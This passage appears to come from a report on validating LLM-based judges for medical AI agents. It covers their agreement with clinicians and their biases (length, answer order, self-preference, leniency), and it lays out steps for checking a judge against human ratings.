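The newest judges in these studies are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they compared answers to clinicians' questions under the same conditions as human specialists. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. All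 three tended to report larger differences between the systems than the specialists did. A developer could have used them to identify the best system, but not to decide whether the second-ranked system was better than the third.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) is closer to a consumer conversation because it tested how models respond when they lack important facts. Two clinicians and four judges, including GPT-5.5, rated the same 50 responses. All four judges passed more responses than the stricter clinician did. But the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47), so it is unclear whether the judges were too lenient or that clinician was too strict. For a safety check, the cautious assumption is that the judges were too lenient, until more clinicians have rated the same responses.

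All three companies have since released newer models, which none of these studies tested as judges. The newer models may do better, especially on medical knowledge. It is less clear that their ratings will reflect clinicians' priorities, since a model can correctly identify preeclampsia as dangerous and still differ from a clinician on whether a particular answer needed to mention it.

### Known biases

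Judges often favour longer answers. In the study by Pakull and colleagues, the judge chosen for its good agreement with experts rated summaries of medical reports 1.3 points higher than the experts did for succinctness, on a five-point scale, and lower for thoroughness. Such a judge would tend to reward longer text. However, DeLucia and colleagues cite a test that used criteria written for each question and found no sign of this bias. An evaluator can check for it by adding harmless filler to some replies and seeing whether their scores rise.

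When an automatic judge compares two answers, their order can decide which one it prefers. Pakull and colleagues showed judges each pair of hospital discharge summaries in both orders, and the judges reversed their choice in 17 to 34% of cases. Evaluators should run both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, four of five models passed their own answers more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Five of six comparisons within a family showed a similar preference. Favouritism could explain this, but so could shared errors, because a model that gets a fact wrong when it answers will probably get it wrong when it judges. Shared errors are more worrying for safety, because a judge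 that misses the same drug interaction as the agent would pass the agent's answer.

Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove the general preference for AI text. In the comparisons by Pakull and colleagues, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time, while the selected judge preferred it 66.3% of the time. Other judges switched to the AI-written text more readily than the model that wrote it did, so Pakull and colleagues suspect that the models share a preference for the style of AI writing.

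**Failure to abstain.** The physicians in the German exam study could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise. The typical physician declined for about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of those to the hardest. The automatic judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never declined. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a judge to identify the cases that need a specialist.

Leniency is harder to correct because it changes with the cases being scored. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5 was the most generous of three judges on one set of cases but scored another set 15 points lower than physicians did. On that second set, Gemini gave the responses an average of 74%, while GPT-5 gave the same responses 59% and Claude gave them 57%. If the pass mark had been 70%, the responses would have passed only with Gemini as the judge.

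Combining several models into a jury helps only if they make different mistakes. The ten-model jury in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* was much better at checking facts than any of its members. In the study by Williams and colleagues, using a jury increased the number of matching criteria by one out of eleven, and on the German exam questions it brought almost no improvement. A jury in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* had an average correlation of −0.07 with the specialists' rankings, worse than two of its three models alone.

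More detailed instructions do not reliably help either. Written guidelines helped the lay raters in Winslow and colleagues' study, but detailed rules increased the rating-scale error of all six judges that Pakull and colleagues tested. Example ratings reduced the error for several of those judges, but the same kind of examples made one judge miss more clinical errors in a different task.

### Faults that appear only across turns

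Nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers or documents, so it can't show whether automatic judges detect faults that span several turns, such as when the agent asks the user for a fact and then ignores it. HealthBench's judge would miss most of these faults because it grades only the last reply.

Checking an automatic judge's scores for whole conversations against experts' scores can prove little, as an evaluation of a Japanese chatbot about HPV vaccination shows. In *Japanese AI Agent System on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three volunteers posed as different kinds of user and held 31 conversations with the chatbot. The judge scored each conversation from 0 to 5, and three experts scored 12 of them as a check. The judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 points on average, which the researchers describe as close alignment.

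However, the judge gave all 31 conversations a 5 for both topic flow and professional tone, and its scores for remembering earlier turns averaged 4.94. A rule that gave every conversation a 5 would have passed the same check about equally well. The 12 conversations evidently included few bad ones, if any, so the result can't show whether the judge would detect one. None of the three whole-conversation scores covered medical correctness, which the judge scored only for individual answers.

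A better test would include deliberate faults. The evaluator could copy conversations that experts have passed and make one change to each copy. In one, the agent no longer asks about other medicines. In another, it refers to a past operation as upcoming, as AMIE once did. The judge's verdict should change only on the criterion that the fault affects. This test takes little work, and the right answer is known because the evaluator made the fault.

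Automatic judges are easier to validate for some multi-turn criteria than for others. People can check whether the agent asked about medicines before recommending one, so their ratings can serve as a sound standard for the judge. But the clinicians in DistressBench hardly agreed on whether a particular turn was safe, so their ratings can't be used to validate a judge on that criterion.

### Predicting what users will say

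None of the health studies above compared a judge's scores with ratings from the people who had held the conversations. Pakull and colleagues cite research in which judges agreed more closely with lay people than with experts. This is mildly encouraging, but lay readers' ratings can differ from those of users. The good result for empathy on the eye questions came from agreement with an ophthalmologist and a trainee, not users.

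An automatic judge will probably have difficulty predicting users' ratings, because it has only the transcript. Asking a model to play the user and give a rating isn't a proven solution either, because simulated users rated the agent generously in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

A team that has users' ratings can test whether a judge predicts them. The team gives the judge conversations that were not used to write its instructions, asks it to predict each user's rating, and checks whether its predictions are more accurate than a simple guess. In the visit-preparation study, a judge that predicted "prepared" for every survey response about the structured agents would have been right 73.8% of the time without reading any conversations, so a useful judge has to do better. Until someone shows that a judge can do this for consumer health agents, reports should not present its satisfaction or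 trust scores as if they came from users.

A judge can still count visible signs of trouble, such as questions the user ignored, requests the user had to repeat, and complaints. These counts also need checking, but judges do this kind of specific task well.

### Validating a judge

A team that wants to use a judge should first find out which criteria it can handle.

1. **Collect human ratings for each criterion.** At least two suitable people should rate every conversation in the sample independently, with clinicians for medical criteria. The sample needs enough failures. About 60 conversations that experts failed are enough to estimate the share a judge catches to within roughly 10 percentage points. If only 2% of ordinary conversations fail, a random sample would need about 3,000 conversations to supply them, so it makes sense to add difficult cases deliberately.

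2. **Keep some conversations aside.** The team can use one part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and the rest for a single final test. Bokov and colleagues did this when they tuned their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to physicians' ratings on a scale from 0 to 3. On the cases set aside, the average error for factual grounding fell from 1.22 to 0.63 points. For safety, the tuning had reduced the error on the practice cases, but on the cases set aside it rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07. An average over all the criteria would have hidden this.

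3. **Compare the judge with people on the same items.** Correlation alone is too generous, because it doesn't penalise a judge that is consistently too lenient. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also reached human-level kappa. The team should also look separately at conversations on which all the experts agreed. On rating scales, Pakull and colleagues' judges departed furthest from the spread of expert ratings on exactly those items.

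4. **Check whether the conclusion would change.** Pakull and colleagues replaced the experts' verdicts with the selected judge's and found a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons. A developer can do the same with two versions of an agent. If experts prefer version B and the judge prefers version A, a respectable kappa is little comfort.

5. **Repeat the test whenever a model changes.** This applies to the judge's model, since a new version may be stricter or more lenient, and to the agent's, since the judge may favour or misread its style. Running the old and new judges on the same stored conversations shows whether a rise in the scores comes from the agent or from the judge.

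The team can then use the judge for the criteria it passed and leave the others to people. For safety criteria, even a good judge needs continuing checks. The best error-detecting judge in the study by Pakull and colleagues missed about 10% of the major and critical errors, and catching the rest produced many false alarms.

People should therefore review a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 conversations and clinicians confirm that 300 of them are failures. Those reviews don't show how many failures the judge missed. If clinicians also read a random 500 of the other 9,400 conversations and find 5 failures, the judge probably missed about 94 failures and caught roughly three quarters of the total. Because this estimate is based on only 5 failures, the number missed could be anywhere from about 30 to 220.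 A team that needs a firmer answer should read more of the conversations that passed.
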